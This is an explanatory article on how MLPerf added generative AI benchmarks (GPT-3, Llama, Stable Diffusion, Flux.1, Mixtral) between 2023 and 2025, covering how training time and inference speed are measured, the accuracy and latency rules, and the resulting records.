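# How MLPerf added large language model and generative AI benchmarks, 2023 to 2025

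## What does MLPerf measure, and when did it add generative AI?

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, develops the tests and publishes the results. The consortium grew out of MLPerf, which began in 2018, and had more than 125 members and affiliates by 2025 (MLCommons, 2025). The two main suites are MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to produce a working model from data, and MLPerf Inference, which measures how quickly a system answers requests with an already trained model.

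In their early years these suites mostly tested systems on tasks such as recognising images, translating sentences and recommending films. In June 2023 MLCommons added a test that uses GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. By November 2025 it had introduced fourteen tests of generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images.

Before MLPerf, buyers of AI hardware had trouble comparing vendors' claims. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gave the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier whose speed vendors often quoted. It existed in at least five variants, so two companies could both report a "ResNet-50" speed after running different computations. MLPerf fixes the model, the data and the required quality, and submitters compete on hardware and software.

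### How a round works

MLCommons publishes results in numbered rounds, such as Inference v4.0, about twice a year for each suite. Before each round, a working group of members decides which tests to include. For a new test, the group usually forms a small task force of member engineers, who choose the model and data and write a reference implementation. This is published code that defines the model, the data and the correct output. The engineers do not tune it for speed, and submitters, the organisations that enter results, rewrite it for their own machines.

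Most submitters make, sell or rent out AI hardware. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) names 27 submitters, including the chip designers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, server makers such as Dell, cloud providers such as Oracle, the University of Florida and one individual, Amitash Nanda. Hardware companies also help write the rules. Mattson worked at Google, and his co-authors came from Intel, NVIDIA, Cerebras, Stanford and Harvard.

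The review is important because competitors both set the tests and take them. A Training submission consists of a description of the system, the log files from each run and all the code needed to repeat it. Participants then check one another's entries against the rules. A submitter whose entry breaks a rule can correct it and resubmit. During the Training review, a submitter may also copy a rival's hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that control how the model learns) and run again, provided that nothing else changes. MLCommons publishes the results only after this review.

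Checks of the first Inference round, in 2019, found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf released 166 of the results (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019, *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*). Some systems had missed the accuracy target or the time limit, and some submitters had misread the rules.

MLPerf's closed division is meant for direct comparison, so entries must use a model equivalent to the reference, with the same data and quality target. In the open division, submitters may change the model or the training method if they perform the same task and document their changes. Open results can demonstrate a new technique but are generally not comparable with closed results or with each other. Submitters also label each system as available to buy or rent, a preview of a product due soon, or research.

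MLPerf gives no overall score. Submitters choose which tests to enter, and averaging the results would mean treating translation, for example, as equal in importance to image recognition. Vendors can therefore highlight their best results. After Inference v6.0 in April 2026, The Decoder noted that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel had all claimed top spots, using different models, scenarios and system sizes.

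### How Training keeps time

MLPerf Training measures time to train, which is how many minutes a system needs to bring a model to a fixed quality target. Quality is checked on data held back from training.

Mattson and colleagues explained why a simpler test, counting the examples a system processes per second, can mislead. Large systems process examples in big batches to keep all their chips busy, but a model may learn less from each example when the batches are bigger. ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through its data to reach the target with batches of roughly 4,000 images. With batches of roughly 16,000, it could need more than 80, which raised the total computation by 30%. A system's finishing time could therefore improve much less than its processing speed. Low-precision arithmetic, which saves time by storing numbers with fewer digits, can also make the simpler test misleading, because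 the damage to accuracy may appear only late in training.

The clock starts when the system first touches the training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target. The original rules excluded the time spent starting up the machine, the one-time reformatting of the data and up to 20 minutes of preparing the model. MLPerf's public data sets are much smaller than industrial ones, so these steps would otherwise have taken up an unrealistic share of the total time.

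Chance also affects the result. A model usually starts from random numbers and sees its data in random order, so otherwise identical runs take different amounts of time. The original rules required five runs for image tests and ten for all others. MLPerf then dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest. It still requires repeated runs, including ten for the image-generation test described in MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* (2025).

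A training time means little unless you know the size of the machine. By November 2025, NVIDIA could complete one language-model test in 24 seconds (0.40 minutes) using 512 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. MLPerf publishes the number of chips beside each score but does not adjust the score for the machine's size or price.

### How Inference uses LoadGen

MLPerf Inference tests how systems answer queries using a model that is already trained. MLPerf supplies a program called LoadGen, short for load generator, which sends the queries and times the replies. Every submitter must use the same LoadGen, so the timing doesn't depend on the submitter's own code.

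LoadGen has two modes, and a result needs both. In accuracy mode it sends the entire data set through the system, and a separate script checks the answers. In performance mode it sends enough queries to measure speed. In 2019 most tests required accuracy within 1% of the reference model running at full 32-bit precision. ResNet-50, for example, scored 76.46% at full precision, so an entry had to reach 75.70%. Submitters could use that margin to run the model at lower precision, but they could not retrain it or store answers to repeated queries.

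The speed of a system depends heavily on how the queries arrive, so Reddi and colleagues defined four scenarios. Two of them, single-stream and multistream, imitate devices such as a phone or a car with several cameras. The other two are more relevant to data centres:

- In the offline scenario, LoadGen makes all the queries available at once and the system may process them in any order. The score is throughput, the amount of work that the system completes per second.
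- In the server scenario, queries arrive at random times, as they would on a busy website, and the system must answer almost all of them within a latency limit, or maximum delay. The score is the highest average arrival rate that the system can handle while meeting that limit.

In 2019 the server limit was 250 milliseconds for translation, and up to 3% of queries could exceed it. For image tests the allowance was 1%. Checking such a small share of failures takes a large sample, and Reddi and colleagues calculated its size much as a pollster would. If *p* is the share of queries that must meet the limit, they set the margin of error at *m* = (1 − *p*)/20. The number of queries is then

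*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *z* is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. For *p* = 0.99 this comes to 262,742 queries, which they rounded up to 270,336.

The latency limit reduced throughput because systems are most efficient when they group many queries together, and a deadline leaves less time to collect a group. Systems that ran the translation test lost between 39% and 55% of their throughput in the server scenario compared with the offline scenario, and those that ran ResNet-50 lost between 3% and 35%. An offline score is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform when users are waiting.

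### Speed is not ability or safety

Both suites set a minimum quality requirement, and MLPerf gives no credit for exceeding it. In the closed division, every system also runs an equivalent model. A record on a test that uses Llama, Meta's family of language models, therefore reflects the chips, network and software. It does not show whether Llama reasons better than a competing model or refuses dangerous requests.

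MLCommons tests the safety of large language models with a separate benchmark, AILuminate, which examines what a model writes in response to prompts. AILuminate results do not affect MLPerf scores. MLCommons has since extended the benchmark to French, in partnership with the AI Verify Foundation.

### The suites before 2023

The first Training round had seven tests: one for image classification, two for object detection, two for English-to-German translation, one for film recommendation and one for the board game Go. Inference began with five, covering image classification, object detection and translation. Training included BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, from 2020 until 2025. By March 2023, Inference also included medical imaging and speech-to-text, according to *Performance Characterization of using Quantization for DNN Inference on Edge Devices* (2023).

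These tests were reasonable choices for their time, but they did little to measure a system's fitness for generative AI, partly because their models were much smaller. The largest model in the first Inference suite, a translator called GNMT, had 210 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The version of GPT-3 that MLPerf adopted has 175 billion, more than 800 times as many. A model that large does not fit in a single chip's memory, so engineers have to split it across many chips, and the connections between them start to affect the speed. A test whose model fits on one chip cannot measure this effect.

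Generative models also work differently. An image classifier processes a picture once and returns a label, so each query takes about the same amount of computation. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a round of computation for each, so a long answer takes far more computation than a short one. David Kanter, who heads MLPerf, told VentureBeat in 2023 that inference differs from training because a language model doing inference is "fundamentally performing a generative task". BERT was not a substitute for a generative model because it learns to fill in missing words in a passage and does not write long replies. The translation tests came closer, but they used small models that produced single sentences. Nothing in the original suites resembled an image generator, which typically starts from random noise and removes it over many steps.

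### The generative additions, 2023 to 2025

The table gives the month MLCommons published each round's results. It leaves out new tests that do not generate text or images in this sense, such as those for recommendation, graph data and speech recognition.

| Round | Month | Model | Task | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training v3.0 | June 2023 | GPT-3 175B | Pretraining a language model | None |
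| Inference v3.1 | September 2023 | GPT-J | Summarising news articles | None |
| Training v3.1 | November 2023 | Stable Diffusion v2 | Training an image generator | None |
| Inference v4.0 | March 2024 | Llama 2 70B | Generating text | None |
| Inference v4.0 | March 2024 | Stable Diffusion XL | Generating images from text | None |
| Training v4.0 | June 2024 | Llama 2 70B with LoRA | Fine-tuning to summarise government documents | None |
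| Inference v4.1 | August 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B | Question answering, maths and code | None |
| Inference v5.0 | April 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | Question answering and other text tasks | None |
| Inference v5.0 | April 2025 | Llama 2 70B Interactive | Generating text under tighter latency limits | None |
| Training v5.0 | June 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | Pretraining a language model | GPT-3 175B |
| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning through maths, questions and code | None |
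| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Summarising news articles | GPT-J |
| Training v5.1 | November 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining a language model | BERT |
| Training v5.1 | November 2025 | Flux.1 | Training an image generator | Stable Diffusion v2 |

These entries match MLCommons' own announcements. MLCommons introduced the GPT-3 test together with an updated recommendation test, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons* (2023). Five months later, when MLCommons (2023) added Stable Diffusion, eleven submissions included GPT-3. Submitters adopted GPT-J faster. In its first round, 15 of the 26 submitters sent MLCommons results for it, which is unsurprising for a model with only 6 billion parameters.

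In 2024 MLPerf added other kinds of generative work. With the addition of Llama 2 70B and Stable Diffusion XL, generative models made up a third of the Inference tests, according to working group co-chair Miro Hodak in MLCommons' *New MLPerf Inference Benchmark Results Highlight The Rapid Growth of Generative AI*. The next Training round added fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a particular job. MLCommons' *New MLPerf Training Benchmark Results Highlight Hardware and Software Innovations in AI* describes the method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. Inference v4.1 then added Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token (MLCommons, *New MLPerf Inference v4.1 Benchmark Results Highlight Rapid Hardware and Software Innovations*). The table omits Training v4.1, from November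 2024, because all the generative tests AIwire (2024) listed for it came from earlier rounds.

In mid-2025, MLCommons began to retire generative tests as well as add them. GPT-3, GPT-J and Stable Diffusion v2 each lasted four rounds, or about two years, whereas BERT had stayed in the Training suite for five years.

Submitters also shifted toward generative AI, and in April 2025 Llama 2 70B overtook ResNet-50 as the Inference test with the most submissions. By November, four of the seven Training tests were generative, and the other three covered recommendation, graph data and object detection. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), Kanter said the focus on generative AI had drawn some attention away from other uses of AI.

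## How does MLPerf time the training of a model too large to train in full?

MLPerf times only a small part of the training. Training GPT-3 in full could take weeks and cost millions of dollars, according to StatNano (2023), and submitters have to run each test several times. MLCommons therefore gives every submitter the same checkpoint, a saved state of the model, and measures how long each system takes to improve it by a fixed amount. The hard part is finding a stretch of training that is short enough to be practical but still puts the same demands on a machine as a full run.

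### GPT-3 175B

GPT-3 learns by predicting the next token in a passage of text. MLPerf takes the text from C4 (the Colossal Cleaned Common Crawl), a collection of web pages containing about 174 billion tokens.

At 16-bit precision, the model's parameters alone fill about 350 gigabytes, and training needs more memory still. Kanter (2023), in *MLPerf*, says the reference implementation needs at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar AI chips). Submitters usually divide the work in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives different text to different groups of chips, tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a layer, and pipeline parallelism spreads the model's 96 layers across different chips. All three require the chips to exchange results constantly.

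MLPerf measures the model's progress by its log perplexity, the average prediction error per token on held-out text:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the held-out text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the correct token at position *i*. Raising *e* to the power *L* gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 16 means that the average uncertainty in the model's predictions is the same as in a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

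The checkpoint starts with a log perplexity of about 2.777, and the clock stops when the system reaches 2.69. This means perplexity falls from about 16.1 to 14.7. The system measures its progress after every 24,576 sequences, or about 50 million tokens. Reaching the target takes about 1.3 billion tokens, which Kanter put at 0.4% of GPT-3's full training. Each submitter runs the test three times and reports the median.

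Sources disagree about how much training the checkpoint had already received. The reference settings specify 4,000 steps, each using 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

1,536 × 2,048 × 4,000 ≈ 12.6 billion tokens

Kanter gives almost the same figure, 12.5 billion. In its 2025 account of the test's successor, MLCommons gave 12.6 trillion, but it almost certainly meant billion. The larger figure does not fit the settings, and the engineers would have had to go through all of C4 more than 70 times to reach it.

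Choosing this stretch of training took on the order of 100 experimental runs and more than 600,000 accelerator-hours. MLCommons needed settings that produced similar learning in different software frameworks and number formats, so that the test would not favour the system its engineers had used to design it. MLCommons also had to choose a target well short of a finished model. StatNano described this target as a point from which further training would be expected to lead to convergence, when a model stops improving much.

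Only Intel's Habana Labs, NVIDIA, and NVIDIA with the cloud provider CoreWeave entered the test in its first round, in June 2023. The smallest system, with 256 of Intel's Gaudi2 chips, took a little over seven hours. Per chip, NVIDIA's H100 was 3.6 times as fast. Part of that gap came from software, because NVIDIA was already using 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 and Intel had not yet enabled it on Gaudi2 for this test.

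### What did the GPT-3 records measure?

NVIDIA and CoreWeave set the first record, 10.9 minutes, in June 2023. Five months later NVIDIA cut it to 3.92 minutes on a machine with three times as many GPUs, so the faster time doesn't by itself show rapid progress in chips or software. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the minutes gives GPU-minutes, a rough measure of how much chip time each run used.

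| Round | H100 GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 512 | 64.3 | 32,900 |
| June 2023 | 768 | 44.8 | 34,400 |
| June 2023 | 3,584 | 10.9 | 39,100 |
| November 2023 | 4,096 | about 8.5 | about 34,900 |
| November 2023 | 10,752 | 3.92 | 42,100 |

The 8.5 minutes follows from NVIDIA's report that 4,096 GPUs in November performed nearly 28% better than 3,584 had in June. NVIDIA did not state the time directly.

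Between the two records, GPU-minutes rose from about 39,000 to 42,000. The 2.8-fold gain in speed therefore came from using more GPUs, each of which did slightly less work per minute. Improvements to NVIDIA's software cut training time by about 10% on systems of 512 and 768 GPUs, but on the largest machine the overhead of coordinating so many chips cancelled out that gain.

NVIDIA's *Acing the Test* described the result as 93% efficient, because three times the GPUs delivered 2.8 times the speed. That calculation overstates the efficiency because it compares a large system running new software with a smaller one running old software. Comparing the two November results avoids this problem: 2.6 times as many GPUs (10,752 rather than 4,096) delivered about 2.2 times the speed, for an efficiency of about 83%, which is still good for a machine of that size. Microsoft Azure also finished in 4.01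 minutes on a separate system with 10,752 GPUs, so the result did not depend on one unusually well-tuned machine.

NVIDIA also used its record to estimate how long a full training run would take. It assumed 3.7 trillion tokens, an amount that earlier research had identified as the best use of computing power for a model of this size. If 1.3 billion tokens take 3.92 minutes, then

(3.7 trillion ÷ 1.3 billion) × 3.92 minutes ≈ 11,200 minutes

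or 7.7 days, which agrees with NVIDIA's figure of eight days. *Acing the Test* rounded the timed portion down to one billion tokens, and anyone who starts from that number will get about ten days instead.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result holds only if more than 10,000 GPUs keep up the same pace for over a week. A run of a few minutes gives little evidence of how much time hardware failures, restarts and saving the model would add, so eight days is probably a lower limit for that machine and software.

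StatNano reported a much shorter estimate from Abhi Venigalla, a researcher at the AI company MosaicML, who thought the slower June machine's 10.9 minutes would scale up to about two days. The two estimates are compatible if they assume different amounts of data. If the timed portion is 0.4% of GPT-3's original training, the full run would take 250 × 10.9 minutes, or 1.9 days. NVIDIA's 3.7 trillion tokens are more than ten times as much text as GPT-3 originally used.

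### Stable Diffusion v2 and Flux.1

In November 2023, MLPerf added Stable Diffusion v2 to the suite, a model that learns to generate images from written descriptions. During training, software adds noise to captioned images and the model learns to remove it. The model works on a compressed version of each image instead of individual pixels, which reduces computation.

This test is much smaller than the GPT-3 one and benefits less from very large machines. NVIDIA needed 10.02 minutes with 64 H100 GPUs and 2.47 minutes with 1,024. Sixteen times as many GPUs gave only about four times the speed, and GPU-minutes rose from about 640 to 2,500. Because there is less work to divide, each chip in a large system spends a larger share of its time communicating. Bigger batches may also have made each training example less useful, as Mattson and colleagues found with ResNet-50.

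NVIDIA sped up the test with software changes. FlashAttention-2, a more efficient way of computing how the parts of an input relate to one another, sped it up by 21%, and removing points where the GPUs had to wait for the main processor added another 11%. The test kept getting faster as new chips arrived, and MLCommons reported that eight-processor systems ran it 2.28 times as fast in June 2025 as they had six months earlier.

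In November 2025, Flux.1, a newer image generator, replaced Stable Diffusion in the benchmark. NVIDIA trained Flux.1 to its target in 12.5 minutes on 1,152 Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. Stable Diffusion took NVIDIA a fifth of that time in 2023, on slightly fewer and older chips, so the new test is considerably more demanding.

### Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B with LoRA

Far more organisations adapt an existing model than train one from scratch. Kanter's rough guess in 2023 was about 1,000 organisations adapting models and 100 training their own. In June 2024 MLPerf added a test for those adapting models, which fine-tunes Meta's Llama 2 70B to summarise government reports.

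The task force considered full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter in the model; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model using people's judgements of its answers; and methods that adjust only a small number of parameters. It preferred the last group because those methods are simpler and need less computation. MLCommons chose LoRA from this group, citing its low memory use and popularity. MLPerf did not add a reinforcement learning test until November 2026.

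A language model stores most of its parameters in large matrices, or grids of numbers. To each frozen matrix *W*, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. Training changes only *A* and *B*, so the number of values to learn falls from *d* × *k* to *r* × (*d* + *k*).

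Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16. Full fine-tuning would adjust 16,777,216 values, while LoRA would adjust 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. This saves a lot of memory because training software keeps several extra numbers for every value it adjusts. It saves less computation, since every token still passes through all 70 billion original parameters.

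The data set, GovReport, contains long reports from the Congressional Research Service and the US Government Accountability Office, which suited the task force's aim of testing long inputs. The task force settled on inputs of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,100 words, the most that would fit on a single machine with eight accelerators. The GPT-3 test used 2,048 tokens and the BERT test used 512.

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. It is slow to compute because the model must first write the summaries, so the task force instead used the model's average prediction error on the tokens of the reference summaries. The task force found a correlation of 0.9 between this error and the ROUGE scores, which is strong enough for a speed test but leaves about a fifth of the variation in ROUGE unexplained (1 − 0.9² = 0.19).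 A system that reaches the target has probably learned to summarise about as well as the reference model, but the test does not check its summaries directly.

The task is short enough that MLPerf requires ten runs. As usual, it drops the fastest and slowest and averages the rest. The task drew 30 submissions in its first round, compared with eleven for GPT-3 in November 2023.

### Llama 3.1 405B

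In June 2025 MLPerf replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a newer model from Meta with more than twice as many parameters. The test still uses C4 and log perplexity, but its sequences are four times as long, at 8,192 tokens.

The task force first tried to repeat the GPT-3 method. It trained the model on 32 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint and resumed training from there several times. The results varied too much between runs. With only three runs per submitter, luck could have made a machine look faster than it was.

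According to MLCommons, a model is still in a very early and unstable phase of training after 32 billion tokens. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. GPT-3's checkpoint had been trained on about 0.07 tokens per parameter and the new one on about 0.08, yet the GPT-3 test was stable enough to use.

The task force then tried the finished model that Meta had released, which gave much more consistent results. But Meta had already trained this model so thoroughly that it would learn nothing new from C4, which made C4 unsuitable for a test of learning speed.

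The task force solved this by replacing Llama's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens and gives each one an identification number. Meta's original tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The replacement, from the French company Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B model, has 32,000. Llama stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the test loads only the first 32,000 rows. Most of those rows were trained for different pieces of text than the ones they now represent, so the model has to learn the new vocabulary. The rest of its network starts out fully trained and therefore stable.

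The clock stops when log perplexity on 5,760 held-out sequences reaches a fixed target, and the score is again the median of three runs. MLCommons also restricts hyperparameters: most are fixed, and formulas based on the batch size set a few others, such as the learning rate. Submitters cannot search for better settings or borrow a rival's, as they can in tests that need less computing. Without this rule, a company able to afford dozens of trial runs would have an advantage unrelated to its system's speed.

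Nobody would normally train a model this way, but the result is a good guide to the speed of each training step. The system performs nearly the same calculations as in ordinary pretraining, holds a model of the same size in memory and sends similar amounts of data across its network. These are what buyers of large systems most need to compare.

This short test is a weaker guide to how well a system learns. The number of steps depends on how quickly a finished model adapts to a new vocabulary, and such a model may respond differently to large batches or low-precision arithmetic than one learning language for the first time. Mattson and colleagues warned that damage from low precision may appear only late in training, and this test could miss it. Extrapolating from the result to a full training run, as NVIDIA did with GPT-3, would also be harder to justify.

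### Llama 3.1 8B

The 405B test requires at least 256 GPUs, which excludes most organisations. In November 2025 MLPerf added a smaller version that uses Llama 3.1 8B. It replaced the BERT test and can run on a single server.

A model with 8 billion parameters is small enough to avoid the problems of the larger tests. MLCommons starts its training from random weights, so there is no checkpoint to choose, and uses Meta's tokenizer. The target is a log perplexity of 3.3. Submitters can adjust the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the initial warm-up period, but their model must learn at a rate consistent with MLCommons' reference runs. The test is therefore closer to ordinary pretraining than the 405B version, although it covers only the beginning.

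### Results in June 2026

The table compares the fastest times from November 2025 with those that NVIDIA listed in June 2026. All of them come from systems with NVIDIA chips.

| Test | November 2025 | June 2026 | Change in GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 minutes, 5,120 GPUs | 7.07 minutes, 8,192 GPUs | 51,200 to 57,900 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 0.40 minutes, 512 GPUs | 0.40 minutes, 512 GPUs | None |
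| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 minutes, 512 GPUs | 4.46 minutes, 1,024 GPUs | 2,700 to 4,600 |
| Flux.1 | 12.5 minutes, 1,152 GPUs | 17.1 minutes, 512 GPUs | 14,400 to 8,800 |

The 405B record repeats the pattern of 2023. According to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, Microsoft Azure set the record by using 60% more GPUs to run about 40% faster. The best time for Flux.1 got worse, but that run used a smaller system with newer chips and far less chip time.

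Wccftech found no entry from a rival platform in the largest test, 405B. In the LoRA test, NVIDIA took 0.40 minutes with 512 GPUs and the nearest rival took 8.27 minutes, but these times are hard to compare without knowing the size of the rival's machine. The LoRA test is also so short on large systems that they have little room to show further improvement.

The Llama 3.1 405B test lasted only three rounds. NVIDIA (2026) listed seven tests for Training v6.1 in November 2026, including LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B and Flux.1, but the 405B test was not among them.

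## How does MLPerf test systems that generate text and images?

MLPerf sends every system the same prompts, times the text or images it produces, and checks that they are about as good as the same model's output at full precision. This check was simple for image classifiers because each picture had one correct label. But a question can have many good answers of different lengths, so MLCommons needed new ways to judge a reply and measure the work needed to produce it.

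### GPT-J 6B

The first generative inference test, in September 2023, used GPT-J to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In AIwire's *MLPerf Releases Latest Inference Results and New Storage Benchmark* (2023), Kanter said MLPerf chose a small model because many organisations lack the computing power or data for a very large one. The test uses 13,368 articles, which average about 781 tokens, and limits each summary to 128 tokens.

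An entry had to reach 99% or 99.9% of the ROUGE score that GPT-J got at 32-bit precision. MLPerf measured speed in articles summarised per second. A system could have raised that number by writing shorter summaries, so its total output also had to be more than 90% as long as the reference model's.

In the server scenario, 99% of summaries had to be finished within 20 seconds, with no separate limit on when the first word appeared. The limit was easy to meet. Intel reported that its Gaudi2 chips produced 79 summaries per second in the server scenario, compared with 84 offline.

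MLCommons counted 15 submitters in its announcement, but 11 organisations and 30 results in a later post. The higher figure is probably right, because Kanter listed all 15 by name in a talk that September. The lower one may cover only some of the entries, such as those in the closed division.

### Llama 2 70B

MLCommons also wanted a larger test, based on GPT-3, for 2023 but postponed it because of technical problems. In March 2024 it added a test based on Llama 2 70B instead, and most later language tests use the same method.

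The task is to answer single questions. MLCommons considered using whole conversations but decided against it because they were hard to score and time. The 24,576 questions come from OpenOrca, a public collection that includes a million answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. Questions and answers can each be up to 1,024 tokens long.

A language model answers in two phases. In the prompt phase, the system processes all the tokens of the question together and produces the first token of the answer. In the generation phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Calculation speed mostly limits the prompt phase, while memory speed mostly limits generation because the chips must reread the model's parameters at every step.

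To avoid reprocessing earlier text at each step, the system stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. Kanter gave a formula for its size:

2 × bytes per number × layers × width × tokens × batch size

GPT-J has 28 layers and a width of 4,096. At 16-bit precision, or two bytes per number, one text of 2,048 tokens needs

2 × 2 × 28 × 4,096 × 2,048 ≈ 940 million bytes

or nearly a gigabyte. A dozen such texts take up about as much memory as the model itself, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

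Because long answers take more work than short ones, MLPerf counts the tokens that a system generates per second, not the queries.

### Checking the answers

MLPerf compares each system's answers with the reference answers in OpenOrca, using three versions of ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Llama 2 70B scored 44.43, 22.04 and 28.62 at 32-bit precision. An entry must reach at least 99% of each score, or 99.9% in the stricter category. Every entry in the first round met the stricter target.

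This rule stops submitters from gaining speed by damaging the model, for example by rounding its parameters too coarsely. Meeting it does not show that the answers are correct. Suppose the reference answer is "The treaty took effect in 1648" and a system writes "The treaty took effect in 1658". Five of the six words match, for a ROUGE-1 score of 83%, but the answer is wrong. A correct answer in different words could score much lower. The scores are also averages over thousands of answers, so a few very bad ones may barely change them.

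ROUGE can also fail to detect a change in answer length. In 2024 NVIDIA removed some of Llama 2 70B's parameters and entered the smaller model in the open division. It ran 33% faster offline and still met the 99.9% target, but its answers were shorter.

In the closed division, answers must average within 10% of 294.45 tokens, or between about 265 and 324. The lower limit prevents a system from cutting its answers short, which would keep its cache small and reduce the work needed to produce each token. Padding the answers would spread the work of reading each question over more tokens, so there is also an upper limit.

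Three further checks compare the answers with what the system reported to LoadGen, the program that times the test:

- The first token of the answer must match the first token reported. Otherwise a system could send a meaningless token immediately to meet the time limit.
- The answer can contain only one end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a reply. This prevents a system from writing past the end to collect more tokens.
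- The number of tokens in the answer must match the number reported, so a system cannot claim tokens it never produced.

LoadGen measures accuracy and speed in separate runs, so passing the accuracy run doesn't prove that the answers in the speed run were equally good.

### How long can a reply take?

In the server scenario, Llama 2 70B has two time limits. Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait before the reply begins, and time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between later tokens. For a reply of *n* tokens, the total time is

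*T* = TTFT + (*n* − 1) × TPOT

The original limits were 2 seconds for the first token and 200 milliseconds for each later token. A typical reply of 294 tokens could take up to 2 + 293 × 0.2 = 60.6 seconds. In April 2025 MLCommons added a version called Llama 2 70B Interactive, which lowered the limits to 450 and 40 milliseconds. The same reply must then finish in 0.45 + 293 × 0.04 seconds, or about 12.2 seconds.

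MLCommons based the original limits on reading speed. A gap of 200 milliseconds between tokens gives five tokens per second, or roughly 240 words per minute, which is about as fast as an average person reads. MLCommons acknowledged at the time that some uses, such as writing code, need faster replies.

For the Interactive version, MLCommons studied industry research, user surveys and the speed of services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity in late 2024. It concluded that users need a median speed of 20 to 50 tokens per second. The limit of 40 milliseconds per token requires 25 tokens per second, and MLCommons applied it at the 99th percentile so that replies would stay fast when a service is busy. It set the limit for the first token at 450 milliseconds because users expect a reply to start almost instantly.

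Results from September 2025 suggest that the original limits had become too easy. NVIDIA listed its best speeds on Llama 2 70B as 12,934 tokens per second per GPU offline, 12,701 in the server scenario and 7,856 in the interactive one. The server speed, under the original limits, was less than 2% below the offline speed, while the interactive speed, under the new limits, was 39% below it. Speed per GPU is not an official MLPerf score, and the three records may come from different machines, but the gap is large enough to show that the new limits made the test harder.

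### Stable Diffusion XL

Stable Diffusion XL, from Stability AI, turns a written prompt into an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The test uses 5,000 captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. The model turns random noise into a picture in 20 steps. In the server scenario, the limit is 20 seconds per image, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*.

No single picture is the correct response to a caption, and small changes in hardware or precision can alter many pixels. MLCommons therefore uses two broader measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the generated images as a group with real photographs. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its features, and FID compares the two sets of lists:

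FID = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average features of the two groups, *Σ*₁ and *Σ*₂ are matrices describing how those features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID means the groups are more alike. FID doesn't use the captions, so a system could score well with realistic images that don't match them. The second measure, the CLIP score, uses another neural network to estimate how well each image fits its caption.

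An image-generation entry must have an FID between 23.01 and 23.95 and a CLIP score between 31.69 and 31.81. A system with an FID below 23.01 fails, even though a lower FID is supposed to mean better images, because the ranges are used to check that all systems are running the same model, not to reward image quality.

Both measures can disagree with human judgement, so MLCommons added a check by people. Each submitter hands in ten images for randomly selected prompts, and other submitters inspect them during the review. An image that is only noise or is unrelated to its prompt disqualifies the entry. MLCommons also gives every system the same starting noise, so the images should look similar, which makes a faulty one easier to spot.

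In the first round, NVIDIA generated 13.7 images per second offline with eight H200 GPUs, a version of the H100 with larger and faster memory. Five months later, the same number of H200s generated images 27% faster. According to NVIDIA, most of the improvement came from using 8-bit numbers in the part of the model that removes the noise.

### Mixtral 8x7B

Mixtral, added in August 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains eight sets of parameters called experts. A small network called a router picks two of them for each token and combines their results. Because the router chooses separately for each token, one answer can use all eight experts, although MLCommons described the model as sending each query to some of them.

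Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each token, less than a fifth as many as Llama 2 70B uses. However, NVIDIA's eight H200s generated only 1.9 times as many tokens per second with Mixtral as with Llama 2 70B (59,022 compared with 31,303). This may be because the system still has to keep all of Mixtral's parameters in memory, and when it serves many users at once, their tokens may need every expert. The two tests use different questions, so this comparison is only approximate.

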